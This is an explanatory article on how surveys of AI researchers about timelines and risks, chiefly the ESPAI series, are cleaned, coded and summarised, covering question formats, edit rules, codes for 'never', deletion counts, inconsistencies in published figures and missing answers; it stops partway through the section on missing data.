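# How surveys of AI researchers on timelines and risks are processed: coding, error checks, missing answers, indices and small samples

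## The surveys and what a raw answer looks like

In surveys of AI researchers, people who publish on artificial intelligence estimate when machines will reach certain abilities and how likely various good and bad consequences are. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. People mostly cite its results as single figures. The 2023 round, for example, produced a 50% chance that unaided machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad.

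A published forecast such as 2047 is calculated from a few numbers that each participant typed about their own expectations. The researchers remove some answers, repair others, fit a curve to each person's numbers and average the curves. Changes in this processing can alter the published figure even when the answers stay the same. AI Impacts first gave 2059 as the year by which its 2022 respondents saw an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task. By January 2024, the figure calculated from the same answers was 2060, a small change for a forecast that spans decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference to small changes in the code and better data cleaning.

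### One participant's record

Take an invented participant in the 2023 survey. Part of the record might look like this:

| Question | Form of the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a machine can fold laundry, with 10%, 50% and 90% probability | three typed numbers | 3, 6, 15 |
| Years until machines can do every occupation, with the same probabilities | three typed numbers | 15, 60, 200 |
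| An occupation likely to be among the last that machines can take over | written comment | "kindergarten teacher" |
| Long-run impact on humanity of machines that outperform humans at every task | five percentages that add to 100 | 20, 35, 20, 15, 10 |
| Probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | one percentage | 5 |
| Concern that AI helps to spread false information | rating | "substantial" |

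The five percentages cover outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst kind. Because they must total 100, the first four determine the fifth, and a participant who raises one percentage must lower another, which isn't true of five separate ratings. This participant's 10% for extremely bad outcomes is consistent with the 5% for extinction or disempowerment, because the worst category also includes other disasters and the five-way question is conditional on the machines existing.

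Participants do most of their typing in the date questions. Each participant forecast four narrow tasks from a list of 39, with three numbers for each. Those who also received the occupation questions gave three numbers each for four named occupations, one occupation of their own choosing and finally all occupations together, so they typed up to 30 numbers about dates alone.

Real records are less tidy than the invented one. Grace and colleagues found that some participants typed a calendar year, such as 2033, when the question asked for a number of years. Others wrote "never" or "<20". Well-formed answers also vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares chatbots with the researchers surveyed in 2023, whose data are public on the Open Science Framework, a repository for research files. The 1,321 researchers who answered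 the extinction question in the wording above gave estimates from 0% to 100%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a single summary number depends a good deal on which statistic is chosen.

### Two formats for a date

A question about when something will happen produces three pairs, each a date and a probability. AI Impacts collects the pairs in two formats. It randomly assigns half the participants to each format and keeps them in that format throughout to limit confusion.

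In the fixed-probabilities framing, the questionnaire gives the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and the participant types the number of years until the probability that the milestone is feasible reaches each value. In the fixed-years framing, the questionnaire gives the dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the participant types the probability that the milestone will be feasible by each date.

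Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance of some milestone within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 40. She types 10, 20, 40 if she is given the probabilities and asked for the years, or 10, 50, 90 if she is given the years and asked for the probabilities. Someone with settled beliefs would convey the same forecast either way, but in practice the format affects the answers. In the 2023 sample, the half given fixed years put the date for AI outperforming humans at every task about twice as far off as the half given fixed probabilities.

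The formats also leave the analyst with different work. With fixed probabilities, the participant's second number is the 50% date, so the analyst doesn't need to calculate it. But the numbers have no upper limit, and a participant who thinks the probability will never reach 90% has no number to enter. With fixed years, every answer lies between 0 and 100, but the 50% date may not be recorded. A participant who enters 2%, 10% and 30% has indicated only that the date lies beyond the last year listed. Any exact year for that person comes from the curve the analyst chooses to extend.

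An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), handled "never" differently. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and also fixed the probabilities at 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents picked a year from a menu running from 2012 to 5000 or ticked a box marked "never". The menu rules out stray text and mistyped years, and the box keeps "never" separate from the numbers. Extreme answers were still possible, and across all respondents the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 while the mean was 2081.

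In the fixed-years format, ESPAI's most quoted question, about machines that outperform humans at every task, asks for forecasts at 10, 20 and 40 years, while the questions about other milestones use 10, 20 and 50. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that the discrepancy entered an earlier survey by mistake and that they kept it for consistency. This choice is defensible, because switching to 50 years would have made the 2023 questionnaire uniform but harder to compare with earlier years. The discrepancy does little harm to fitted forecasts, since a curve can be fitted to a point at 40 years as easily as to one at 50. It can mislead anyone who compares the third answers directly, because 60% within 40 years is a stronger claim than 60% within 50.

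### Two definitions of "everything"

ESPAI has two milestones for machines that can do all human work. The first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labor (FAOL), arrives when no occupation is left in which people would still do better work, or cost less, than the machines that someone could build for it. Both definitions set aside work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Respondents are also told to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so a job counts as automatable even if no employer ever buys the machine.

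Respondents forecast FAOL about 70 years later than HLMI. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, FAOL should come no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the forecasts differ this way, but the questions differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI question tells participants to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", a condition that Müller and Bostrom had used in the same words. The FAOL question, unlike the HLMI question, comes after forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Trial interviews also led the team to suspect that people picture physical work when they read "occupation", or slip back into thinking about adoption.

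The survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues fielded in 2019 uses a third definition. Its "human-level machine intelligence" requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each. This is a lower bar than "every task", but the abbreviation is also HLMI, so any series that combines dates from the two surveys needs a warning that the definitions differ.

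A narrow task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. A participant may therefore give a date well before any product exists.

### Who sees which question

No participant in ESPAI answers the whole questionnaire. At several points, the survey software randomly assigns each person one of several questions or blocks. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, most questions go to 5 to 50% of participants. This lets the researchers cover more topics without making the survey longer for anyone. It also explains why many questions have far fewer answers than the survey has participants. Of 2,778 participants in 2023, 1,714 contributed to the HLMI forecast, 774 answered on FAOL, and about 250 gave estimates for each narrow task.

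If 2,778 people each forecast 4 of 39 tasks, each task receives at most about 285 forecasts on average (2,778 × 4 ÷ 39). The design therefore explains nearly all of the drop from 2,778 participants to 250 forecasts per task, and skipped or deleted answers explain the small remainder. Because each task goes to a random sample of participants, the answers estimate the view of all participants without bias. The estimate is noisier than if everyone had answered, by a factor of roughly 3.3 (the square root of 2,778 ÷ 250).

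The draws for different blocks are independent of each other, apart from the date format, which stays with the participant. The shares are unequal on purpose, since the researchers gave more participants to the questions they thought more important. The extinction question had three wordings in 2023:

- 1,321 people answered about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general;
- 661 answered about the same outcome through human inability to control advanced AI systems;
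- 655 answered about future AI advances within the next 100 years.

Together these make 2,637 people, or 95% of the sample, who each answered one version. A reader who notices only the 655 might conclude that three quarters of the participants refused to discuss extinction. AI Impacts wrote its *FAQ* partly to correct this misreading. The 2022 survey also used random assignment, but its sample was much smaller, and only 149 people answered the general wording.

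When participants receive different versions of a question, researchers have to decide whether to merge the answers. For the question of how much society should prioritise AI safety research, half the recipients saw an older list of examples and half saw a slightly longer one. Grace and colleagues compared the two groups with a Welch t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would produce. They found no significant difference (p = 0.564) and pooled all 1,329 answers. They reported answers to the three wordings of the extinction question separately. For dates, they combined the two question formats with equal weight, despite the large difference between them.

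Random assignment also limits what the data can show. Some participants received the HLMI question and others the FAOL question, according to the results page that a user of the LessWrong forum reposted as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The 70-year gap is therefore a difference between two groups of people. It does not show that any individual holds both views, and nobody can check the records for participants who contradict themselves.

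### The main surveys

For the 2023 survey, the ESPAI team collected about 21,800 authors' names from papers published the year before at six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them and sent each person an individual invitation that described the subject only vaguely. After a $50 reward substantially raised participation in a pilot, the team offered it to everyone. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had invited authors only from NeurIPS and ICML. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors* that respondents from the four added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. The questions have hardly changed from round to round, which makes the series useful for tracking opinion over time.

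The 2024 survey went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an October article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses. The researchers removed 472 of those responses (23%) because they had invited the respondents by mistake, which left 1,580 for analysis. The cleaning rules that Grace and colleagues set out for 2023 include no similar exclusion. Press coverage does not give the test for a mistaken invitation, the edit rules or the fitting method, so the processing of the 2024 answers could not be checked.

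O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) ran a survey that, by AI Impacts' account, was 53% larger than ESPAI 2023 and had a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts also says that the team selected the population themselves by a method that is not transparent, and apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. This account comes from ESPAI's lead author, who was defending her own survey by comparison, so its judgements deserve more caution than its counts. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, very probably this one, in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. Such replies are not probability estimates, and the percentage depends on how the researchers sorted them.

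The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a standing panel every month. Its report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists, and compares their forecasts with those of the general public. Many LEAP questions have answers that can be checked later. For example, in spring 2026 panelists forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the longest such task was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the research organisation METR added a stronger model to the benchmark, so early and late respondents could have based their forecasts on different facts.

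In another LEAP question, panelists predicted what share of the panel would later judge that the world most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario, then restored the question's wording after criticism. No later calculation can turn a forecast of other people's judgments into the probability of an event.

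| Survey | Fielded | Population | Invited | Responded | Main question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 1,634 | 352 | dates, outcome percentages, ratings |
| Zhang et al. | 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | about 3,000 | 524 | dates, ratings of trust and governance |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | random half of 2021 NeurIPS and ICML authors | about 4,300 | 738 | as 2016, plus extinction probabilities |
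| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 20,066 | 2,778 | as 2022, plus AI traits and concern ratings |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | 2023 authors at six venues | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | largely as 2023 |
| O'Donovan et al. | published 2025 | AI researchers whom the authors selected | roughly 100,000, from the 4% rate | about 4,250 | includes written answers |
| LEAP | monthly | experts; general public | standing panel | varies by month | dates, quantities, forecasts of panel verdicts |

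### From records to published figures

Between the stored records and a published figure lie the following steps, roughly in this order. Few surveys need all of them.

1. Check the typed answers. The analyst decides which ones count as errors, and whether to repair them, delete them or let them stand.
2. Sort the gaps. An empty cell may come from random assignment, a skipped question or an early exit, and the analyst decides which gaps to ignore and which to fill.
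3. Code the written comments. Someone has to choose the categories and decide how closely two coders must agree.
4. Turn each participant's three pairs into a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year. The decision is which family of curves to fit.
5. Combine the curves into one forecast. The options include averages and medians, and the two date formats need a weight.
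6. Build indices from ratings or outcome percentages. The analyst picks the items and the number of points each answer is worth.
7. Compare the respondents with the people who were invited, and decide whether to give some groups more weight.
8. Attach a margin of uncertainty, which requires a decision about the population that the sample is supposed to represent.

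## Checking for errors and implausible values

Before fitting a curve to the answers, analysts use edit rules to decide which answers are mistakes. An edit rule consists of a condition that an answer must meet and an action to take if it doesn't. For example, analysts might require every probability to be between 0% and 100% and delete any that isn't.

An analyst can correct, delete or flag a problem answer. Correcting it means replacing what the participant typed with what they apparently meant, which makes sense when the answer has only one sensible reading, such as "10%" in a field that expects a bare number. Deleting it means leaving it out of the results, which makes sense when the answer is impossible and the analyst can't tell what the participant meant. If an answer is odd but possible, the analyst can keep it and flag it, then run the calculation with and without it. Official statisticians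 make much the same distinction between hard edits, for values that cannot be true, and soft edits, for values that only look unlikely.

Distinguishing errors from extreme opinions matters more than usual in surveys about the future of AI, because there is no record to check answers against. An analyst who doubts a reported income can sometimes look at tax data, but cannot look up whether a researcher is wrong to expect a 3,000-year wait. Deleting such answers as implausible would make respondents appear to agree more than they do. The ESPAI team mostly avoided this by checking whether answers were intelligible and self-consistent, and leaving extreme opinions alone.

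### The rules for date questions

In 2023, Grace and colleagues edited the answers to the date questions in five ways:

1. When a number came with text and had one clear reading, they kept the number, so "10%" became 10 and "<20" became 20. They deleted other text.
2. When a participant typed a calendar year instead of a number of years, they subtracted 2023, so 2033 became 10. They treated every value above 2000 and below 3000 as a calendar year.
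3. When the probabilities fell over time, they deleted the answer.
4. When the three probabilities added up to 100, and the same participant had given falling probabilities on another question, they deleted that answer too.
5. When a participant wrote "never", "infinity" or something equivalent, they entered 100,000,000 years.

The second rule applies to the fixed-probabilities framing, in which participants type durations. The preprint assigns it to the fixed-years framing, apparently by mistake. The fourth rule can apply only to the fixed-years framing, because the probabilities in the fixed-probabilities framing are always 10, 50 and 90, which add up to 150.

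Here are the rules at work on some invented answers:

| Participant | Framing | Typed | After the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fixed probabilities | 2033, 2045, 2075 | 10, 22, 52 |
| B | fixed probabilities | <20, 40, 100 | 20, 40, 100 |
| C | fixed probabilities | 30, 200, never | 30, 200, 100,000,000 |
| D | fixed probabilities | 100, 500, 2500 | 100, 500, 477 |
| E, first question | fixed years | 60, 30, 10 | deleted |
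| E, second question | fixed years | 20, 30, 50 | deleted |
| F | fixed years | 20, 30, 50 | 20, 30, 50 |
| G | fixed years | 10%, 40%, 80% | 10, 40, 80 |

A's and G's answers are handled well because each has only one sensible reading. B's answer, "<20", could mean any number below 20. The rule picks the latest, which moves answers of this kind a little further into the future, but that is probably still better than discarding B's forecast.

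The rule for calendar years fails for D, who really does expect to wait 2,500 years for a 90% chance. Subtracting 2023 leaves 477, which is less than the 500 years D gave for a 50% chance. If the code checks the order after it converts the years, it will delete a forecast that was consistent as typed. If it checks the order first, a participant who typed 2040, 30 and 60 will lose an answer that conversion would have turned into a sensible 17, 30 and 60. Grace and colleagues describe the rules but not the order in which they applied them. A better rule would look at all three numbers together and convert a value only if the numbers rise afterwards. This gives the right outcome for A, for D and for the participant who mixed a calendar year with numbers of years.

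The rule probably does little damage in practice. It leaves answers of exactly 2,000 and exactly 3,000 unchanged, and these are the round numbers that someone with a very long forecast is most likely to type. The date by which HLMI has a 50% chance also doesn't depend much on whether one person expects to wait 477 years or 2,500. The rule has more effect on the distant parts of a forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recalculated the 2023 results for AI Impacts. With the team's original method, the FAOL forecast reaches 80% only in 2843, which is far enough away for a few answers of 477 instead of 2,500 to affect the result.

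### Falling probabilities and split probabilities

E's first answer gives a 60% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 10% within 50. It can't be right as it stands, because anything feasible within 10 years is also feasible within 20. But there are at least three ways to repair it:

- E may have typed the numbers in reverse, and meant 10, 30 and 60.
- E may have given the chance that machines still can't do the task, and meant 40, 70 and 90.
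- E may have divided 100% among three periods, and meant 60, 90 and 100.

The year when the chance reaches 50% is 20 to 50 years away on the first reading, 10 to 20 on the second, and less than 10 on the third. Deletion is the right choice because any correction would be a guess that could shift the forecast by decades.

The third reading also explains the rule about sums of 100. E's second answer of 20, 30 and 50 rises as it should and would be a good forecast on its own. It is suspect only because E seems to have split 100% among periods elsewhere. F gave the same three numbers but never gave falling probabilities, so F's answer stays. Many honest forecasts, such as 10, 30 and 60, happen to add up to 100, so deleting all of them would probably remove more good answers than bad ones.

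Still, the rule misses anyone who splits 100% across the three periods in rising shares. That may be fairly common, because the last period (years 20 to 50) is three times as long as either of the others (now to year 10 and years 10 to 20), and a person who splits will often give it the largest share. If F meant a 20% chance in the first period, 30% in the second and 50% in the third, the correct cumulative answer is 20, 50 and 100, which puts the 50% date 20 years away. An analyst who keeps 20, 30 and 50 puts it 50 years away.

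Mistakes like this would push forecasts later in the fixed-years half of the sample, which gives later dates, so they may account for some of the gap between the framings. An analyst could look for them by counting how often the three probabilities add up to exactly 100, compared with 90 or 110. People who like round numbers should produce all three totals at roughly similar rates, so a large excess at 100 would suggest that some respondents split 100% across the three answers. The analyst could then flag the answers that add up to 100 and recalculate the forecast without them.

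The survey software could also refuse impossible answers. According to Grace and colleagues, participants could not give an invalid answer to the question that asked them to divide 100% among five outcomes. A similar check on the date questions would have stopped text, calendar years and falling probabilities as participants typed them. But participants who misunderstood the question may change their numbers until the software accepts them, and the analyst then loses evidence of the misunderstanding, such as falling probabilities.

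### "Never" as a number

A respondent who writes "never" in the 90% field has expressed a clear opinion, and deleting that answer would bias the forecast towards people who expect the milestone to arrive. Replacing "never" with 100,000,000 years keeps the respondent in the sample. How much this replacement affects the result depends on which statistic the analyst calculates.

The median hardly notices. It depends on the order of the answers, so a "never" at the top of the list counts as one more long wait whether the code is a thousand years or a hundred million. The mean is another matter. Adamczewski gives both for the FAOL question in the fixed-probabilities framing, before any curve-fitting:

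| Probability of FAOL | Median wait (years) | Mean wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 508,000 |
| 50% | 70 | 784,000 |
| 90% | 100 | 1,010,000 |

The 100,000,000 years used to code "never" accounts for almost all of these means. About 387 people, half of the 774 who answered on FAOL, would have seen this framing. If two of them wrote "never" for the 10% question, their entries add 200,000,000 ÷ 387, or about 517,000 years, to the mean, which is close to the reported 508,000. By the same arithmetic, about three people wrote "never" for 50% and about four for 90%. If the team had used a code of 1,000,000 years instead, the same answers would have given a first mean of roughly 5,000 years.

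The published forecasts avoid this problem because the team averages probabilities for each calendar year rather than waiting times. For any year this century, a curve that reaches 90% in a million years is practically the same as one that reaches it in a hundred million. Grace and colleagues report that their analysis was insensitive to the exact value used for "never". To test whether forecasts had changed since 2022, they used Yuen's test, which compares averages after dropping a set share of the highest and lowest answers. The codes for "never" are among the first answers dropped. On this measure, the wait for a 50% chance of HLMI had shortened by about 12.5 years.

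The 2022 survey instead replaced "never" with the largest number of years that any other respondent had given. This makes one person's recorded answer depend on someone else's. If the largest other answer is 500, "never" is recorded as 500 years, but if one more participant joins and answers 10,000, it becomes 10,000. A fixed, absurdly large number such as a hundred million looks less natural but is better, because nobody can mistake it for a real answer and it doesn't change when the analyst looks at a subgroup.

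Neither code can represent what C in the invented table believes, which is that machines have a 50% chance of managing the task within 200 years but that the chance will never reach 90%. A curve for C would have to level off below 90%. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forecasting AI Progress*, the report on the 2019 survey, that the type of curve they and the ESPAI team fit always approaches 100% eventually, although respondents may believe that HLMI might never arrive. Fitting this curve therefore turns "never" into "extremely late". That is harmless in a forecast of this century, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how many researchers think the milestone is impossible. Müller and Bostrom measured this directly by including a separate "never" box.

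Grace and colleagues made a smaller substitution of the same kind in the answers to ESPAI's questions about past progress. The survey asked participants how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered since they joined it, and the team projected the remaining time from the answer. If someone says 20% after five years, the remaining 80% would take another 20 years at the same pace. An answer of 0% makes the calculation divide by zero. Three people gave that answer, and the team changed it to 0.00000000098989, which implies a wait of billions of years. The team reported the median projection, 19 years, which three enormous values among hundreds of answers can't move far.

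### How many answers the checks removed

The counts for the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from the journal version by Grace and colleagues, are as follows:

| Reason for deleting the answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fall over time | 92 (38 participants) | 555 (206 participants) |
| Probabilities add up to 100, with a fall elsewhere | 27 (16 participants) | 117 (67 participants) |
| No numeric probability | 6 | 21 |
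| No numeric year | 15 | 95 |
| Total deleted as invalid | 140 | 788 |
| Date answers checked | 5,218 | 17,793 |

Assuming no answer appears in two rows, the team deleted 2.7% of date answers as invalid in 2022 and 4.4% in 2023. These figures exclude the incomplete answers it also deleted, which are missing data rather than errors. Even if all the answers deleted as invalid in 2023 belonged at one end of the scale, the true median would sit at about the 48th or 52nd percentile of the remaining answers. For the question about a 50% chance of HLMI, where the typed answers have a median of 20 years, this could hardly move the median by more than a few years, and the deleted answers are unlikely to all belong at one end.

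The 206 participants with falling probabilities made the mistake an average of 2.7 times each, while the average participant answered between six and seven date questions, so many of them probably got some questions right and others wrong. This fits the idea that they were splitting 100% among periods, because a split sometimes rises and sometimes falls, but occasional carelessness would produce much the same pattern.

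For 2023, the earlier preprint lists 196 participants with falling probabilities, compared with 206 in the journal version. It gives 7 as the number of them whose answers added up to 100, compared with 67 in the journal. Both versions base the HLMI forecast on 1,714 answers and the FAOL forecast on 774, and both arrive at the same dates, so the difference looks more like a corrected count than a change to the rule. The journal figures are the ones to cite.

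Zhang and colleagues used similar rules in 2019 but counted respondents instead of answers. Of their 524 respondents, 214 gave no forecasts. Of the remaining 310, the team excluded 12 (3.9%) because their probabilities did not rise over time and 2 because they had typed unintelligible text, which left 296. In ESPAI 2023, 7.5% of participants gave falling probabilities at least once, and 3.1% of answers had this error. The higher share of participants doesn't mean they were less careful, because they had more questions on which to make the mistake.

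The wording of the two rules also differs slightly. ESPAI's rule applies to probabilities that fall, while Zhang and colleagues require probabilities to be "monotonically increasing". Read strictly, the second rule would exclude an answer of 0%, 0% and 10%, which is a legitimate forecast for someone who sees no chance within 20 years. Such answers are common. In the 2023 FAOL data that Adamczewski tabulates, the median answer in the fixed-years framing was 0% for 10 years and 2% for 20. Zhang and colleagues made only 12 exclusions, so they probably accepted ties.

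According to AI Impacts, O'Donovan and colleagues apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. That figure can't be compared with the 4.4%, which counts single answers rather than whole questionnaires. AI Impacts doesn't say why the team excluded them, so the 20% could reflect careless answers, strict rules or a problem with the mailing list.

The checks on ESPAI's other questions removed few answers. The team deleted two extinction probabilities that were below 0 or above 100. For each concern scenario, it left out between 2 and 22 answers of "I don't understand". It also left 29 people out of the published percentages on what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic. They had answered "other", which wasn't an error but didn't fit on the scale from "much slower" to "much faster".

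### Answers that pass every rule

Some errors show up only when the analyst looks at all the answers to a question together. ESPAI asked participants to imagine that only half as much of some input, such as researcher effort or funding, had been available over the past decade, and to estimate how much less AI progress there would have been. Any answer from 0% to 100% is valid, but Grace and colleagues found many more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some participants had misunderstood the question.

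The team had reason to be suspicious of answers of 0% and 100%. An answer of 0% means that halving the input would have made no difference to the decade's progress, and 100% means that there would have been no progress. Both are hard to defend for an input like funding. A simple explanation is that some people read the scale backwards and reported how much progress would remain instead of how much would be lost. Someone who thought halving the input would change nothing would then type 100. The team could not tell these people from those who meant what they typed, so it kept all the answers and published a warning about the whole question alongside the results.

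The warning deserves more attention because it affects one of the preprint's conclusions. Grace and colleagues take participants' fairly even ratings of the five inputs as evidence against the common view that cheap computing drives AI progress. Backward answers could also make the ratings look even. Suppose that participants who understood the question put the loss at 70% for one input and 40% for another, a gap of 30 points. If a fifth of all participants read the scale backwards, the averages become 62% and 44% (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30, and 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60), and the gap shrinks to 18 points. Until someone tests the question with clearer wording, the even ratings are weak evidence.

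Unusually many extreme answers do not always point to an error. Adamczewski's box plots of the unprocessed answers show that more than a quarter of those who gave a probability that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2073 typed 100%. Being certain about a job fifty years from now may be overconfident, but it doesn't suggest that the participant misread the question. An analyst has to consider what someone giving the extreme answer would have to believe, and no edit rule can do this automatically.

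Commercial survey firms also look for people who rush through a questionnaire or fill it in twice. The exclusions listed by Grace and colleagues for 2023 and by Zhang and colleagues include no test for either. Duplicates are unlikely in ESPAI because each author received a private link by email. Rushing is more plausible, since the survey paid $50. The team estimated a median completion time of 16 minutes, so one could flag everyone who finished in less than a third of that, about five minutes, and see whether their forecasts differ. Deleting them would be a mistake, because some participants drew shorter sets of questions, and a researcher who has thought about these matters for years may answer quickly.

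### Errors in the published figures

The people who process the answers also make mistakes, and readers can catch some of them without access to the data by checking whether the published numbers agree with each other. This often takes only a little arithmetic.

The 2023 preprint states that all but four of the 39 tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, but then lists six tasks that would take longer. The journal version says "all but six". The preprint also reports a p-value of 0 for the change in HLMI forecasts, which this kind of test cannot produce, and the journal version gives .0001. Peer review or a later check evidently led to both corrections.

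Other problems remained uncorrected. Both versions say that between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave human extinction or severe disempowerment a "greater than 10%" chance, but elsewhere they describe the same percentages as the share who gave *at least* 10%. Since 10% is a popular answer, the two descriptions can't both be correct. The percentages must include people who said exactly 10%, because for the wording about human inability to control AI, the reported share is 51% and the median answer is 10%. If more than half had answered above 10%, the median would also be above 10%.

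Another small error concerns the 32 tasks that appear in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Their expected dates moved earlier by 1.0 year on average, and both versions report a standard deviation of 2.0 and a standard error of 0.18. The standard error of an average is normally the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. For 32 tasks this gives 2.0 ÷ 5.66, or 0.35, about twice the printed value. The team may have used another method, but neither version describes one. The conclusion holds with either figure, since a shift of 1.0 year is almost three times the larger standard error.

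The most serious conflict is in the preprint's comparison of people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines with people who had thought little about them. In one table, 71% of those who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%. In another, the same group's median for that answer is 5%, which is impossible if 71% of the answers were above 10%. The figures for extremely good outcomes conflict in the opposite direction, with only 41% of the group above 10% but a median of 15%.

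Most likely, someone swapped the two percentages. If 71% belongs to good outcomes and 41% to bad ones, and if "above 10%" again means "at least 10%", every figure in the two tables fits. The totals also support this explanation. Across the whole sample, 38% of people, or roughly 1,030 of 2,704, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The first table, as printed, puts about 1,000 of them in the two groups it covers, which leaves almost none among the roughly 970 people who had thought about the subject a moderate amount. With the percentages swapped, about 37% of this middle group would have given at least a 10% chance, between the 34% of those who had thought less and the 41% of those who had thought more.

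The swap is an inference from the printed numbers, and only the data can confirm it. As printed, people who have thought hard about the subject are about twice as likely to see a serious risk of disaster. With the swap, the difference is 7 percentage points. The main text of the journal version reports only the direction of the difference (participants who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes higher credence), which holds in either case. The 71% should be checked before it is quoted.

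Some mismatches come from rounding rather than error. The journal version's percentages for whether AI systems in 2028 will be able to explain their decisions add up to 101 because the team rounded each one separately. It also helps to check what each number counts before comparing it with another. In the preprint's table of HLMI forecasts, the 259 responses for 2016 include invalid ones, while the 461 for 2022 and the 1,714 for 2023 were counted after cleaning.

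### Keeping a record of the cleaning

Analysts usually write edit rules after they have seen some of the answers, since few people would anticipate an answer like "<20". They may then also see how each rule changes the result, and come to prefer the rules that give the result they expected. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they analyse the data, limits this risk, but only for the edit rules listed in the plan. The ESPAI team preregistered the 2023 survey and its analysis on the Open Science Framework.

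Analysts can still depart from a plan. Zhang and colleagues had planned to combine forecasts as the 2016 ESPAI team did, but chose a different method that they considered more accurate. They disclosed and explained the change, and also ran the planned analysis, which gave much the same year for a 50% chance of HLMI. Readers can see both results and judge the change for themselves. The same approach would work for an edit rule that the analyst adds late.

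A cleaning log records, for every change, the participant's code number, the question, what the participant typed, what the analyst stored instead and which rule applied. Anyone with the log can undo a single rule and see how the results change. Without one, it can be impossible to say why a figure moved. For example, the 2022 HLMI forecast shifted from 2059 to 2060, and a reader can't tell how much of the shift came from the new code and how much from the better cleaning. The team could have separated the two effects by running the new code on the old cleaned data.

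The choice of tools also affects whether an analysis can be repeated. For the 2023 survey, the team cleaned and analysed the data with R, SPSS and Google Sheets. An R script repeats the same steps whenever it is run, but a manual change to a spreadsheet cell leaves no script to rerun. Adamczewski found a related problem in the earlier analyses, which relied on notebooks (documents that mix code and results) whose parts had to be run by hand in a particular, undocumented order. Running them in another order may make the code stop or, worse, finish with a different answer.

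He replaced the notebooks with a new program, published it with the source data and added automatic tests. He describes the analysis as reproducible for the first time, and AI Impacts plans to use the program for future rounds. When he applies the team's original method, the program gives 2047 for a 50% chance of HLMI, as published. For FAOL it gives 2110, while the published year is 2116. He doesn't explain this six-year difference. It is small compared with the 70-year gap between FAOL and HLMI, but larger than the one-year change that cleaning and code made to the 2022 HLMI forecast.

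Even a good program covers only what happens after the data reach it. The file that the preprint links to contains "anonymized and cleaned responses", and the enormous means in Adamczewski's table of unprocessed answers suggest that his figures, too, already include the numeric code for "never". Readers can use such data to try a different curve or average, but to test the rule for calendar years they would need the answers as participants typed them, such as "2033".

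## Missing answers within the questionnaire

After cleaning, most cells in the ESPAI data file are empty. An empty cell can have four causes, and only skipping and leaving early involve a participant who chose not to answer:

| Cause | What happened | How an analyst can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Not shown | The software drew a different question for this participant | The software's record of what it displayed |
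| Skipped | The participant saw the question and moved on | There are answers to later questions |
| Left early | The participant closed the survey before the end | There are no answers after a certain point |
| Deleted in cleaning | The participant's answer broke an edit rule | The cleaning log or the original file |

To measure how willing people were to answer a question, an analyst has to divide the number of people who answered it by the number who saw it. This is impossible if the file records all four kinds of missing answer as the same blank, so a good file gives each kind its own code. Grace and colleagues partly meet this need by publishing a separate list of how many participants saw and answered each question.

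### When missing answers cause bias

Statisticians sort missing answers by what the gaps depend on, using a classification that goes back to Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s.

Answers are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the participant or on what they would have said. ESPAI creates gaps of this kind by assigning questions to participants at random.

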